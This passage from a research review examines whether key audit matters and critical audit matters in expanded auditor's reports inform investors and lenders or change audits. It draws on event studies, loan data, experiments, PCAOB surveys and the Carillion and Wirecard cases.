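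The other measures are also harder to interpret than a price change in the days around publication. *The art of conversation* warns that researchers do not know whether a KAM's effect should appear at the earnings announcement for the same year or a later one. KAMs may also just reflect uncertainty that investors already knew about but the statistical model left out. The paper's author, Minutti-Meza, also co-wrote the Hong Kong study and both British studies that use AIM companies, so he isn't a neutral judge of the dispute. But Lennox and colleagues, Bédard and colleagues and the PCAOB's staff also found no price reaction, in work he did not co-write.

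The Chinese results are the best evidence that expanded reports can inform investors in a market with few other reliable sources. They are not conclusive, because the AIM study found no similar benefit among small British companies.

### Lenders, wording and regulators' questions

Banks may use an audit report differently from shareholders. A lender wants to know whether the borrower might fail to repay, and has weeks to study the accounts before setting the terms of a loan. *Expanded Auditor's Report Disclosures and Loan Contracting* (Porumb, Zengin-Karaibrahimoglu and colleagues, 2021) compared loans to British companies that had to publish expanded reports with loans to companies that did not. After the rule took effect, companies with expanded reports paid a smaller spread (the interest above a benchmark rate) and received longer loans. These results are consistent with the reports reducing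 lenders' uncertainty about borrowers.

Among companies with expanded reports, those with more risks that only the auditor had mentioned paid higher loan spreads. Having few such risks mostly benefited companies about which lenders had little other information. The number of these risks was unrelated to the length of the loan or how many banks took part.

A bank that investigates a borrower may discover the same problem as the auditor and charge more for it without opening the auditor's report, so the link between risks and spreads does not show that banks learned of the risks from the reports. An event study is less open to this mistake, because a risk that investors already know about should not move the price again on publication day. The fall in spreads relative to companies outside the rule is better evidence of an effect, but it has the same problems as the British share-price studies.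 The companies without expanded reports were different in kind, and audit committees had begun to publish more at the same time.

Studies of the text of CAMs face a similar difficulty. *The art of conversation* reviews a study by Klevak and colleagues of the first American CAMs, published between July 2019 and May 2020. Companies with more extensive CAMs had lower share returns and more volatile prices, and analysts disagreed more about their future earnings. Investors may have taken long CAMs as a sign of risk, but complicated companies tend to have both long CAMs and volatile shares. The study also compared companies with one another only after the rule took effect, and the last few months of the study period fell in the pandemic.

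*Critical Audit Matters and SEC Filing Review* (2026) compares CAMs with the comment letters in which SEC staff ask companies to explain something in their filings. The staff were more likely to ask about notes to the accounts that CAMs referred to, and their letters often raised the same topics as the CAMs. Companies whose CAMs used more uncertain language were also more likely to receive letters on related issues. This is good evidence that auditors pick subjects that matter to an informed reader, as Lennox and colleagues also found in Britain. It is weaker evidence that CAMs told investors anything new, since SEC staff could have found the same problems in the company's own notes.

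The table sets out the main comparisons.

| Study | What the researchers compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gutierrez and colleagues | UK premium-listed companies and AIM companies, before and after the 2013 rule | No change in returns or volume |
| Lennox and colleagues | UK reports with more or fewer risks, and risks that were new or already public | No price reaction |
| Bédard and colleagues | French reports with first-time or new entries | No change in returns or volume |
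| Liao and colleagues | Hong Kong and mainland China, in the year when only one had KAMs | No compelling sign of new information |
| Goh and colleagues | Mainland Chinese companies before and after KAMs | More trading and stronger response to earnings, but no effect on abnormal returns |
| Porumb and colleagues | Loans to UK companies inside and outside the 2013 rule | Lower spreads and longer loans |

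None of the four studies that test abnormal returns in the days around publication against a before-and-after baseline or a comparison group found a clear effect. The positive results come from measures further removed from the report's publication, and more things besides the report can affect those measures. The results may still be right, and a loan contract is arguably a better measure of a bank's opinion than a share price.

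### What a missing price reaction can show

Investors can learn something from a disclosure even if the share price does not react to it. The price can already reflect a risk that most shareholders have never heard of, because the traders whose decisions move the price know about it. A small shareholder who first reads about the risk in the audit report may use that information to question the board or vote against the auditor, without necessarily affecting the price.

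The tests also measure average reactions, which would be close to zero if 3 reports in 300 contained important news and the rest contained none. Researchers could in principle look for those three, but Britain has too few premium-listed companies to give reliable results when divided into many small groups. Annual reports also barely move the share prices of large, actively traded companies, so even a fairly informative page in one of those reports might have no detectable effect.

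However, the studies that found no effect deserve more weight than their number suggests, because journals prefer statistically significant findings and null results are harder to publish. Separate teams still found no effect under several rules, and one of those teams worked for the regulator that had written the rule it studied. Together with the search of earlier documents, these results make it likely that the typical published entry told investors little they didn't already know.

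### Carillion

Investors can know that an estimate is uncertain without knowing that it is wrong. Carillion, a large British construction and services company with about 450 government contracts, is the best-known example. It reported sales of £5.2 billion for 2016, and KPMG gave its accounts a clean opinion. KPMG's report contained three key audit matters (KAMs), on revenue from contracts, revenue from a licensing agreement, and the value of goodwill, which is the amount a company paid for acquisitions above the value of their identifiable assets.

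In July 2017, about four months after the audit report, Carillion wrote £845 million off the value of its contracts. Li and colleagues recount that its share price fell by 39 per cent. More profit warnings followed, and the company collapsed in January 2018. KPMG allegedly failed to challenge management's questionable assumptions about construction revenue and goodwill, both of which it had listed as KAMs.

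The entry on contract revenue, which *The art of conversation* quotes at length, explained the problem accurately. Carillion recorded revenue on an unfinished contract according to the share of the expected total cost it had already spent. If it underestimated the final cost, it would record too much revenue too early. It also counted some claims against customers before the customers had agreed to pay. KPMG wrote that these estimates involved "a high degree of judgement" and described its work, including seven generic procedures. KPMG marked the risk as lower than in the previous year.

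An investor could learn from this that Carillion's profits depended on estimates of what its contracts would cost. But that is true of any large contractor, and revenue was the risk that British auditors disclosed most often. The entry did not show whether Carillion's estimates were cautious or optimistic compared with what KPMG considered reasonable, or how much of its profit depended on claims that customers disputed. The size of the fall in July shows that investors had not known this, although the subject had been public for months.

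A warning would have had to include some of that missing information. Rules requiring more candor might have helped, but only if KPMG had a worse opinion of the estimates than it expressed in its report. If KPMG had accepted management's assumptions, as its critics allege, it had no warning to give, and a fuller description of its findings might have reassured investors.

Minutti-Meza read the expanded reports that preceded scandals at 11 British companies, including Carillion, and at the German payments company Wirecard. In his view, none of them would have helped readers see that the accounts were of poor quality. Wirecard's auditor, EY, did include a KAM about a whistleblower's allegations of false accounting in Singapore in its report on the 2018 accounts. But EY wrote that its audit had given it no reservations about how Wirecard had accounted for these matters. In June 2020 EY refused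 to give an opinion on the 2019 accounts because it could not verify almost €2 billion of the company's cash.

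## How do readers respond when shown a key audit matter?

People who read a key audit matter (KAM) in an experiment often look more closely at the related part of the accounts, and some lose interest in investing. In one set of interviews about KAMs in real reports, about a third of professional investors found them relevant to their work and another third did not. The experimental results are compatible with the lack of a share-price reaction to KAMs, because participants have to read the KAM and know nothing about the company except what the researchers give them.

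### How the experiments work

Researchers cannot tell from a share price who read an audit report or how they interpreted it, so they typically run experiments. They invent a company, write short accounts and an audit report for it, and randomly assign participants to groups that receive different versions. If the versions differ only in whether the report contains a key audit matter (KAM), and one group is much less willing to invest, the KAM is very probably the reason. Outside events, such as a pandemic or a new governance code in the same year, would not explain the difference because they would affect both groups.

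Researchers could also start experiments before auditors had to disclose key audit matters (KAMs), and some did so by testing sample paragraphs that regulators had proposed. Gold and Heilmann (2019), in *The consequences of disclosing key audit matters (KAMs)*, reviewed 22 studies available by August 2018 and noted that most research on KAMs was experimental because the new rules were too recent to have produced much data.

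Minutti-Meza's *The art of conversation* lists several ways these studies suggest a KAM might affect a reader. It might provide new information, make existing information more credible, or direct attention to a risky part of the accounts. It might also forewarn readers and change how much they blame the auditor for a later failure. Researchers have tested this last effect on mock jurors.

### Information and credibility

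Christensen, Glover and Wolfe (2014), in *Do Critical Audit Matter Paragraphs ... Change Nonprofessional Investors' Decision to Invest?*, asked non-professional investors to consider a company whose accounts relied on fair-value estimates. One group received a standard audit report, another received a report with a critical audit matter (CAM) about the significant uncertainty in those estimates, and a third received the standard report with the same information in management's notes. Participants who read the CAM were more likely than either of the other groups to stop considering the company as an investment.

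The researchers concluded that the CAM gave participants information that the standard report lacked, and that participants took the information more seriously when it came from the auditor than from management. The second conclusion is less certain. A reader may skim past a passage in the notes but notice it in the audit report, so some of the difference could be due to attention rather than trust in the auditor.

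The effect weakened when another paragraph clearly resolved the matter. This is important for real reports because a reader who knows the rules can infer from a clean opinion that the auditor was satisfied, even if the entry describes only procedures.

Rapley, Robertson and Smith (2021) compared a report containing a critical audit matter (CAM) with one in which the auditor stated that there were none, in *The Effects of Disclosing Critical Audit Matters and Auditor Tenure on Nonprofessional Investors' Judgments*. Participants who saw the CAM were less inclined to invest. Real investors seldom face this comparison, since the PCAOB expects most audits to produce at least one CAM. When nearly every company has one, its presence alone doesn't help an investor choose between companies.

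In both experiments the auditor's disclosure made the company less attractive, but Elliott, Fanning and Peecher (2020) found that disclosure could also make a company more attractive. They studied how 325 students from a university course on analysing financial statements valued companies whose accounts gave a more or less faithful picture of the business. Participants would pay more for shares in a company with better reporting, and the premium grew when the auditor provided company-specific commentary that helped them recognise it. Fanning explained in Gies College of Business' *Auditor commentary reveals high value investors place on high financial reporting quality* (2019) that investors see better reporting as a form of cooperation.

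Of the experiments, this one gives companies the most reason to welcome expanded reports, because a careful company gains from the auditor's candour. But the commentary helped participants judge the quality of the reporting, which real KAMs, such as KPMG's on Carillion's contracts, rarely do. The experiment therefore supports more informative disclosure than most investors have received.

A KAM may also improve readers' opinion of the auditor. *When do investors value key audit matters* (Moroney, Phang and Xiao, 2021) examined how KAMs affected the perceived value of an audit and the auditor's credibility. Non-professional investors thought better of auditors outside the four largest firms when the report included KAMs, according to a summary in *'Standard KAMs', 'Canary KAMs', and 'Naughty KAMs'* (Maroun, Duboisée de Ricquebourg and Ecim, 2025). The large firms presumably had less to gain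 because readers already trusted them. Greater trust in the auditor helps readers only if the audit was good, which a KAM does not establish.

### Attention, and what it costs

Sirois, Bédard and Bera (2018) used an eye-tracking device to record where on a screen participants looked and for how long. They varied the number of key audit matters (KAMs) in the auditor's report (none, one or three) and whether each came with an overview of the audit procedures. When the report included a KAM, participants reached the related note sooner and gave it relatively more attention. *The art of conversation* treats this as the main evidence that KAMs direct attention.

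Participants who received several KAMs also paid less attention to the rest of the financial statements. That may help readers if the auditor has picked the right subjects, since nobody can read several hundred pages with equal care, but it harms them if the real problem is in a note the auditor did not mention. For example, a reader who follows three KAMs to the notes on goodwill, tax and revenue may never reach the pension note. This is a reason to keep the list short and to worry about how auditors choose what goes on it.

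Eye-tracking measures where people look but does not directly measure whether they understand. A participant may linger on a note because it is important or because it is badly written.

### The wording and the reader

Köhler and two colleagues tested two versions of a key audit matter (KAM) on goodwill, which a company must write down if a business it bought turns out to be worth less than the amount in the accounts. Estimating that worth requires assumptions about future cash flows and interest rates. In one version, small changes in the key assumptions could lead to a write-down, while in the other, only large changes could. The goodwill figure in the first version is clearly more fragile, so readers might be expected to view the company less favorably.

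In *The Effects of Key Audit Matters on the Auditor's Report's Communicative Value*, Köhler, Ratzinger-Sakel and Theis (2020) report that investment professionals judged a company's economic situation to be significantly better when they read that small changes could cause a write-down. Perhaps they took such a frank warning as evidence of a thorough audit, or assumed that the auditor would not have accepted so narrow a margin without good reason, but both explanations are speculative. The result still challenges the assumption that readers will treat a warning as a reason for concern.

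Non-professional investors learned nothing from the key audit matter, and the researchers inferred that they had trouble processing it. Non-professionals did react in the experiment by Christensen and colleagues, but the task was different. It is easier to notice that an auditor has raised a concern than to work out what the sensitivity of a valuation implies about a company.

Later experiments examined the wording more closely. Another eye-tracking study, *The joint effect of investors' trait scepticism and the familiarity and readability* (2022), found that plainer KAMs helped less sceptical investors when the subject was unfamiliar to them, and more sceptical investors when it was familiar. Auditors can't tailor a KAM to each reader's level of scepticism, but the finding may help explain why earlier experiments disagreed.

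*Effects of Attribution and Auditors' Response Readability of Critical Audit Matter* (Huang and Xiao, 2026) varied whether the auditor attributed a critical audit matter to management or to the nature of the accounts, and how readable the description of the auditor's response was. Non-professional investors rated the audit most highly when the auditor attributed the matter to management and described the response readably. With a readable response, attributing the matter to management also led participants to revise their valuation of the company more negatively, because their worse opinion of the company lowered the valuation by more than their better opinion of the audit raised it. Auditors who negotiate their wording with management therefore have a reason to attribute the matter to the nature of the accounts instead.

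### What investors report

Surveys can reach people who use real audit reports, although they depend on what those people say. The PCAOB surveyed investors in April and May 2022 and received 53 complete responses, all from people who analyse companies' finances or governance. Of these respondents, 76 per cent had heard of CAMs and 57 per cent had seen one, up from 63 and 31 per cent two years earlier.

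The PCAOB reports that 60 per cent of respondents thought CAMs gave enough detail about the audit, but only 44 per cent found them easy to understand and 40 per cent thought them tailored to the audit. The PCAOB does not make clear whether the last two percentages are of all respondents or only of those satisfied with the detail. Among investors who had read CAMs, 80 per cent used them to identify risks at a company, 60 per cent to understand management's disclosures better, and 56 per cent to focus on key reporting issues.

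These percentages represent very few people. If 57 per cent of 53 investors had seen a CAM, about 30 had, so the 80 per cent who used CAMs to identify risks can be no more than about 24 people. A random sample of 30 would have a margin of error of roughly 14 percentage points either way, and this sample was not random, because investors who care about audit reports are more likely to fill in a questionnaire about them. The PCAOB warned that its results may not apply to investors in general. The rise in awareness since 2020 is plausible, as CAMs had spread to more companies, but it too may partly reflect who replied.

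The written answers are more useful than the percentages. Twenty-four investors explained why they would or would not use critical audit matters (CAMs) in future. Seventeen said they would, generally to find critical reporting risks and prepare questions for management. The other seven said they would not, generally because CAMs added nothing to what the annual report already disclosed. Investors who suggested improvements asked for more specific language, and some wanted the auditor's view of management's assumptions or the outcome of the audit procedures, which American auditors are allowed to leave out.

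Between 2022 and 2024, Maroun and colleagues interviewed 22 asset managers and 11 asset owners, mostly in Europe and with 15 years' experience on average. Each interview lasted about an hour, so the researchers could ask more searching questions. About 30 per cent of participants considered KAMs relevant to analysing risk, 37 per cent had mixed views, and 33 per cent considered them irrelevant. The researchers recruited participants through two investor conferences and through other participants, so these figures are no more representative than the PCAOB's. The interviews are valuable because they show what investors do with a KAM after reading it.

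Before considering a KAM, the interviewees judged the audit firm that wrote it, largely by reputation, experience and word of mouth. They then wanted to know what each KAM implied about the company, and cared little about how many there were or how a database would classify them. Maroun and colleagues sorted the useful and less useful KAMs into three types and named two of them after interviewees' expressions.

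| Type | What the investor learns | What the investor does |
|---|---|---|
| Standard KAM | The auditor also considers a known risk important | Takes some comfort, or ignores it if the text is generic |
| Canary KAM | A known matter may have strained the company's controls or managers | Asks management more questions and takes more care |
| Naughty KAM | The company has a serious problem that the investor had not heard of, usually in its controls or governance | May change the investment decision |

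A KAM about a restructuring can be a canary KAM. Investors will already know about the restructuring, but one interviewee took a KAM about it as a sign that it "may have been messier than management is letting on". Another interviewee read KAMs on dealings with related parties, such as a director's other company, the same way. The law and accounting standards already regulate those dealings closely, so the interviewee wondered why they had needed so much of the auditor's attention.

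Such KAMs are rare. Maroun and colleagues report the subjects of 50,568 KAMs at listed European companies from 2017 to 2022, and only 899, or less than 2 per cent, concerned internal controls, related-party transactions or compliance with laws and regulations. Almost 6,000 concerned revenue and other income, which the interviewees did not discuss. The most common KAMs may therefore be the least useful to investors like the interviewees.

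Some of the interviewees may also read too much into a KAM. One called a KAM about the systems behind a company's core transactions "a clear red flag", reasoning that management should have had them under control. But core transactions are often significant in an audit simply because they are large, so a well-run company can receive a KAM about them every year. Readers would need the auditor's findings to tell it from a badly run one.

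### Why laboratory effects and quiet markets can both be real

Experimenters give participants the KAM, usually among a few pages of other material, but real investors may never open the audit report. In the PCAOB's survey, more than two-fifths of a group with a professional interest in companies had never seen a CAM, nearly three years after the first ones appeared. A disclosure that strongly affects its readers can still have a weak effect overall because so few people read it.

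The invented company matters more, because participants have never heard of it and a KAM about its uncertain valuations is news to them. A shareholder in a real bank has probably already read about its loan losses, just as British companies had disclosed most of their risks before the auditor described them. The experiment by Christensen and colleagues included management's notes as a rival source, but participants still lacked the analysts' reports, news and past disclosures available about a listed company.

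Many experiments also use students or non-professional investors, who may react quite differently from the professionals whose trades most influence share prices. A private investor who reads a CAM and decides not to buy 50 shares has responded as the experiments predict, but the decision has no visible effect on the market.

A KAM can also be useful without leading to a trade. Most of the interviewees' examples involved confirming what they already knew or asking management another question. The price would move only if management's answers changed the investor's mind, perhaps months after the report came out.

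In experiments, researchers can make KAMs more pointed than auditors usually do, and can vary one sentence while holding everything else constant. Maroun and colleagues cite Deneuve, Filip and Jeny (2023), who found a short-term market reaction to British KAMs that differed notably from the company's earlier ones and from those of other companies in its industry. If that result holds up, the market responds to unusual KAMs much as participants in experiments do, but most published KAMs are too ordinary to test this.

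## Did public disclosure change what auditors and companies did?

Expanded audit reports probably changed what companies wrote about their difficult estimates, but there is little convincing evidence that they changed the audits. One team found that British audits improved after 2013, while another studying the same reform did not. In the United States, almost no audit partners told the regulator they had changed their procedures because of the new rule. These effects matter because they don't depend on how many people read the report. An auditor who expects to describe publicly how they checked a valuation may check it differently, months before the report is published.

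### Why an auditor might work harder

Regulators hoped that auditors would take more care over work they had to describe in public. *Impact of Auditor and Audit Committee Report Changes on Audit Quality* (Reid, Carcello and colleagues, 2015) cites some support for this from earlier research, which found that audits improved when partners had to sign the reports in their own names.

Public disclosure might also give the auditor more leverage over managers. When a finance director insists on an optimistic estimate, the auditor can point out that shareholders will read about it in the audit report. The director may then give way without the auditor doing any additional testing.

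Opponents of the reform expected some audits to get worse. The accounting firm BDO warned that writing the new disclosures could hurt audit quality by taking up auditors' time. Others feared that managers would tell auditors less if what they said might be published.

*The art of conversation* gives three conditions that must hold before expanded reports can improve audits. What the auditor writes must be related to the quality of the audit. Doing a better audit must cost less than the lawsuits and lost reputation it would prevent. The report must also expose poor work that would otherwise stay hidden. This last condition is especially hard to meet because auditors write the entries themselves, and an auditor who tested a goodwill valuation carelessly can still publish a respectable list of procedures.

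### How researchers measure the quality of an audit

Researchers cannot watch audits, so they look for signs of good or bad auditing in the published accounts. The most obvious signs are too rare to be very useful. Gutierrez and colleagues found only 21 going-concern warnings in 1,212 annual observations of British companies. The FRC typically examined about 300 annual reports a year and asked only 15 to 20 companies to correct their accounts or change their practices.

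Most studies therefore use accruals, the part of a company's profit that has not arrived as cash. A company that delivers goods in December and is paid in February records the profit in December, so that year's profit includes money it has not yet received. Most accruals are harmless and fairly predictable, because a growing company will have more unpaid invoices and a factory owner will have more depreciation. But managers can also use accruals to raise profit, for instance by assuming that every customer will pay.

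To separate the two, researchers estimate a company's expected accruals from its profitability, sales growth, and property and equipment, based on other companies in its industry. They call the difference between actual and expected accruals discretionary or abnormal accruals. Suppose a company with assets of £100 million reports a profit of £10 million but takes in £4 million of cash from its operations. Its accruals are £6 million, or 6 per cent of assets. If the estimate was 4 per cent, the discretionary part is 2 per cent. Researchers usually ignore whether the figure is positive or negative, since managers sometimes understate profit in a good year to save some for a bad one. They treat a smaller figure as evidence of a better audit, on the theory that a strict auditor would have resisted the manipulation.

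The measure is crude. A contractor with one enormous unfinished project may have large discretionary accruals even if its accounts are honest, because the model doesn't include information about the project. Averages for hundreds of companies are more informative, but they still depend on how researchers calculate accruals and which years they compare.

### The dispute over the first British reports

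Reid and colleagues compared premium-listed companies in the first year of the new reports with the same companies a year earlier. Among the 227 companies in their accruals test, abnormal accruals fell by 0.019 as a share of assets, a large drop compared with the sample average of 0.068. Companies also became 7.4 percentage points less likely to beat analysts' profit forecasts by a cent per share or less. Such narrow successes are suspicious because managers slightly short of a forecast have an incentive to adjust the accounts to reach it. Both measures improved more than they did at the smaller companies on AIM, which the rule did not yet cover, or at American companies.

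Audit fees did not rise noticeably faster than they had the year before, so Reid and colleagues inferred that auditors had probably gained leverage over managers rather than done much more testing. That would explain better accounts at no extra cost, but the study has no direct evidence of what auditors and managers said to each other. The version published in 2019 also reported that share prices responded more strongly to earnings surprises, which may mean that investors trusted the figures more.

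Gutierrez and colleagues' study of investors also examined audit quality. They found no effect of the rule on discretionary accruals or audit fees. Companies with long audit reports paid higher fees than others of similar size and complexity, but the new disclosures did not cause the higher fees.

Gutierrez and colleagues then tried to find out why their results differed from those of Reid and colleagues. The fall in accruals depended on the formula used to calculate them and on the years in the sample. One formula subtracts operating cash flow from profit, as in the example above. Another calculates accruals from changes in the balance sheet, which can mislead when, for example, a company buys a competitor and takes over its unpaid invoices. Gutierrez and colleagues used the first formula in their main tests and cited earlier research showing important flaws in the second. They could not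 replicate the results on analysts' forecasts or on the response to earnings at all, although these tests covered fewer companies because many had no forecasts.

This considerably weakens the case that audits improved, because a real improvement should still show up under another reasonable formula, but it does not settle the question. *Key audit matters*, a systematic review of 117 papers and reports, describes another British study, by Bens and colleagues (2019), which also compared companies that were subject to the rule with companies that were not. They found lower discretionary accruals, fewer corrections to past accounts and more going-concern warnings. The review concludes that the effect on audit quality remains uncertain.

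Even if the improvement was real, the auditor's report may not have caused all of it. The 2015 paper by Reid and colleagues attributes the improvement to the new auditor and audit committee reports together, and a finance director who gave way on an estimate may have done so because of either report.

Managers might also have found another way to reach their profit targets. *Mandatory disclosure of key audit matters* found that after the British reform managers relied less on accruals and more on "real" earnings management, which means changing the business itself to improve the year's profit. A company might postpone research or offer discounts in December to bring sales forward. An auditor has little reason to object, because the accounts truthfully report the lower research spending and higher sales. If that finding is right, Reid and colleagues may have correctly measured a fall in accruals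 that did shareholders little good, since a cancelled research project can cost them more than an optimistic estimate.

### New Zealand, China and elsewhere

Li, Hay and Lau (2019) found that audit quality and audit fees both rose in New Zealand after the country adopted key audit matters (KAMs). Their study had no comparison group and used samples of only 91 and 122 annual observations. Audit fees rise in most years anyway, so a before-and-after comparison can make almost any new rule appear to raise them.

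The Chinese evidence is mixed, as it is on investors' reactions. Zeng and colleagues (2020) found that audits in mainland China improved after the rule. *The art of conversation* points out that they, like Goh and colleagues, used a small comparison group of dual-listed companies. Liao and colleagues compared the whole Hong Kong and mainland markets and found no link between KAMs and audit quality. Their larger comparison group makes chance a less likely explanation, though companies in the two markets differ in many other ways.

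Bédard and colleagues found no change in accruals, fees or the time taken to publish accounts when France introduced its rule. The later British study of AIM companies also found no change in the cost or quality of audits. *Auditor, client and investor consequences of the enhanced auditor's report* (2022) lists five earlier studies of accruals. Accruals improved in two of them, by Reid and colleagues and by Li, Hay and Lau, and did not change significantly in the other three, from Britain, France and Hong Kong. This list leaves out the studies by Bens and colleagues and by Zeng and colleagues, so it understates the case for improvement. But most of the positive results come from small samples or from the disputed British reform, so it seems more likely than not that audits changed little on average.

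### What American auditors reported, and what the rule cost

In June and July 2021, the PCAOB received 920 complete survey responses from partners who led audits at 18 firms. Some of these partners audited the largest listed companies, and others audited smaller ones. The table combines their answers on critical audit matters (CAMs) with the PCAOB's statistical estimates of costs.

| | Largest companies | Smaller companies |
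|---|---|---|
| Partners who changed audit procedures because of CAMs | 3% | Under 1% |
| Partners who thought CAMs improved communication with the audit committee | 41% | 32% |
| Partners who saw the company change its disclosures because of CAMs | 25% | 23% |
| Share of audit hours spent on CAMs | 1.1% | 1.6% |
| Rise in audit fees after CAMs began | Not significant | 3.0% |
| Rise in audit hours after CAMs began | Not significant | 6.6% |

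Partners chose whether to reply, and may have been reluctant to report new procedures because this might suggest that the old ones were inadequate. Some may also have become more careful without noticing. But 97 per cent or more did not report a change, so these biases would have to be very large to hide a widespread one. The answers are also evidence against the theory that auditors work harder once they must describe their work, though auditors may still have gained leverage, which requires no new procedures.

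The rule does not seem to have made managers or audit committees more guarded. The PCAOB interviewed 12 audit committee chairs and nine company finance officials, and most said their discussions with the auditor had not changed in substance, though some had paid more attention to topics that became CAMs. The rule did not delay audit reports either.

Smaller companies may have faced a larger percentage increase in costs because some of the work on a CAM takes about as long for a small company as for a large one. Fifty extra hours would add 5 per cent to an audit of 1,000 hours but 0.5 per cent to one of 10,000. The PCAOB regarded even the increases at smaller companies as economically modest, and almost all the finance officials called the costs inconsequential.

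The estimated rise in hours is still hard to reconcile with the survey. If partners spent 1.6 per cent of their audit hours on CAMs, that would explain only about a quarter of a 6.6 per cent increase. Auditors may have done more testing that they did not attribute to the rule. The pandemic and new American standards for auditing estimates and using specialists could also have added hours, since both coincided with the extension of CAMs to smaller companies. The PCAOB's staff tried to account for such influences, but cautioned that their statistics and the survey are not directly comparable.

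The four largest firms also spent time preparing. By April 2021, each had spent an average of 26,300 hours on work such as developing guidance and reviewing early drafts, plus 15,500 hours on training. With an average of 818 listed clients per firm, this comes to roughly 51 hours per client, most of it before 2020.

### Companies rewrote their notes

The evidence of change is stronger for companies' own disclosures. In *The Disclosure and Consequences of US Critical Audit Matters*, Burke, Hoitash and colleagues (2023) used difference-in-differences to study the notes to American companies' accounts and found significant changes in those that CAMs referred to. Auditors show clients their drafts well before publication, so a company can revise a note before any reader compares it with the auditor's description.

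*The Disclosure and Consequences of U.S. Critical Audit Matters*, the American Accounting Association's summary of the study, reports that share prices can fall when a CAM is unexpected, although CAMs on average contain no new information for the market. Managers who fear such a fall have a reason to explain the problem to investors before the auditor does.

In the PCAOB's survey, about a quarter of partners had seen a client change its accounts or other reports because of CAMs. Most of these partners said the client had either added detail or made small wording changes to match the CAM. Investors can use added detail, such as the range of losses a bank considered, but they gain nothing when a bank replaces "significant" with "material" to match its auditor.

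None of the nine finance officials the PCAOB interviewed reported making a significant change to disclosures because of CAMs, though several had compared their planned notes with the auditor's draft. Some audit committee chairs, however, described long discussions with management that led to fuller disclosures. These accounts can both be true if most changes were small. We would also expect only about two of the nine officials to come from companies that had changed anything, and officials may not like to credit the auditor with improving notes they wrote.

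The changes do not seem to have spread far beyond the notes. Ahmed (2025), in *The impact of critical audit matters on market behaviour*, examined the section of American annual reports where managers discuss the year's results. That section's length, complexity and tone changed after the rule, but a comparison with other companies showed that CAMs could not explain why. CAMs may therefore influence the note that the auditor cites without making managers more forthcoming in general.

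Some evidence suggests that companies changed their accounting decisions as well as their wording. In *Did Critical Audit Matter Dry Runs Influence Management's Accounting Behavior?*, Robinson studied the rehearsals in which American auditors and their clients drafted CAMs before the rule took effect. Where managers and auditors both considered a topic critical, companies that took part in rehearsals used more conservative accounting for the related items. The public never saw these drafts, so the likely cause is either the discussion itself or the prospect of later publication. If companies had already changed their accounting during the rehearsals, studies that compare the years before and after the rule would miss part of the effect.

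Tax is a useful further test because companies have wide discretion over their tax estimates and a reason to keep their tax planning private. Drake, Goldman and colleagues (2024), in *Disclosure of tax‐related critical audit matters and tax‐related outcomes*, report that 18.5 per cent of their first-year observations had a CAM about tax. *Key audit matters* describes a study by Lynch and colleagues (2021), which found that companies avoided more tax and bought more tax services from their auditor after the auditor stopped reporting tax as a KAM. Perhaps the public entry had restrained them, since tax authorities can read audit reports too. But an auditor may also drop the subject because a dispute has ended, and a company that has settled one dispute may be more willing to try a new tax scheme.

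### Can a disclosure make the auditor more lenient?

An auditor who has warned readers about an estimate may feel less need to correct it. Psychologists call this moral licensing, in which people allow themselves to act less ethically after doing something that makes them feel ethical. The auditor might reason that investors now know the estimate is uncertain, so a small overstatement will not mislead them. The auditor might also see the disclosure as a defence if someone complains later. Experiments with mock jurors give this belief some support. In several, a CAM reduced the blame jurors placed on the auditor, though in another it increased it.

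Asbahr and Ruhnke (2019) found signs of moral licensing in an experiment with auditors. Participants who learned that an accounting estimate would be reported as a KAM proposed smaller corrections to it. This is nearly the opposite of what regulators intended, because drawing attention to a doubtful figure made auditors more willing to accept it.

*Does considering key audit matters affect auditor judgment performance?* reports a similar experiment with 73 experienced auditors from two of the four largest firms in Germany. They assessed a goodwill valuation by a fictional electronics company, and the researchers had planted several clues that the figure was too high. Half the auditors first considered whether to report the matter as a KAM, while the others considered only whether to raise it privately with the company's supervisory body. Those who had considered a KAM thought the valuation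 more reasonable than the others did. Considering a KAM also made auditors less committed to justifying the client's preferred figure, but this opposing effect was weaker.

Ma, Coram and Troshani (2023) found a different result in *The effect of key audit matters and management disclosures on auditors’ judgements*. They gave 50 Australian auditors, most of them partners or directors, a case in which a company valued an asset higher than the audit team's specialists did. Some worked under rules that required key audit matters (KAMs) and others under the old rules. The researchers multiplied each auditor's likelihood of requiring a correction by the size of the correction they proposed. This figure averaged $407,783 with KAMs and $192,593 without. The prospect of disclosure therefore made auditors stricter, mainly when management's own note also explained the uncertainty in detail.

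The same auditors nevertheless felt slightly less accountable for the accounts when KAMs applied, scoring 8.3 out of 10 compared with 9.2 under the old rules. This fits moral licensing, although their decisions do not. The experiment was small, with between 11 and 14 auditors in each group, and 7 of the 27 auditors under the old rules gave a wrong answer when asked whether the KAM standard applied.

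Timing may explain the conflict with Asbahr and Ruhnke. Their participants already had a KAM about the estimate, whereas the Australian auditors knew only that they might have to write one. Auditors may feel they have done their duty to investors once they have written the warning, but before then they may want a figure that will be easy to defend. Ma and colleagues consider their order of events more realistic because auditors choose the final KAMs after discussing corrections with the client. But the American auditors whom Griffith and colleagues interviewed mostly knew their topics well before the end of the audit, so both situations probably occur in practice.

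The studies of real accounts do not show that audits became worse on average, so any harm from moral licensing is either small, confined to certain audits, or offset by greater care elsewhere. The harm may also be avoidable. Bucaro and Estep (2022) found a related effect, in which auditors who had reported a serious weakness in a company's internal controls then accepted more aggressive accounting than auditors who had reported no weakness. In a second experiment, prompting auditors to think about the goal of audit quality reduced the effect. An audit firm could easily add such a prompt to its template for drafting KAMs, although auditors might stop noticing it after the first few audits.

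## Did the reports become boilerplate, and why?

Expanded audit reports have become more repetitive, although they still contain more company-specific information than the old three-paragraph report did. Some of the repetition is accurate, because many companies have the same difficult estimates every year. But auditors also chose much of it. In interviews, American auditors said they kept their entries close to everyone else's, largely to avoid giving the regulator's inspectors a reason to single them out.

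### Three ways to measure repetition

Researchers who want to test the complaint about boilerplate need something they can count. They mostly use three measures:

- stickiness, or how much of a company's report repeats the topics or wording of its report the year before;
- similarity to peers, or how closely an entry resembles entries on the same subject in other companies' reports;
- the share of stock phrases, or how much of a report consists of phrases that appear in many reports.

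Suppose an auditor wrote last year, "We compared management's forecast of copper prices with forecasts by outside analysts." This year the auditor repeats that sentence but adds "and found it optimistic" at the end. One way to score stickiness is to calculate the share of words that belong to a run of at least four words also found in last year's text. The first 12 of the new sentence's 16 words do, so the score is 75 per cent.

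That is a high score, yet the four new words are the ones an investor would most want to read. If the auditor had written, "Our team checked the company's copper price assumptions against independent predictions," the score would be zero, and the reader would have learned nothing new. A similarity score is therefore a poor guide to the value of any one entry. It is more useful for comparing large groups of reports, provided researchers score them all the same way, because different methods can give very different scores for the same pair of texts.

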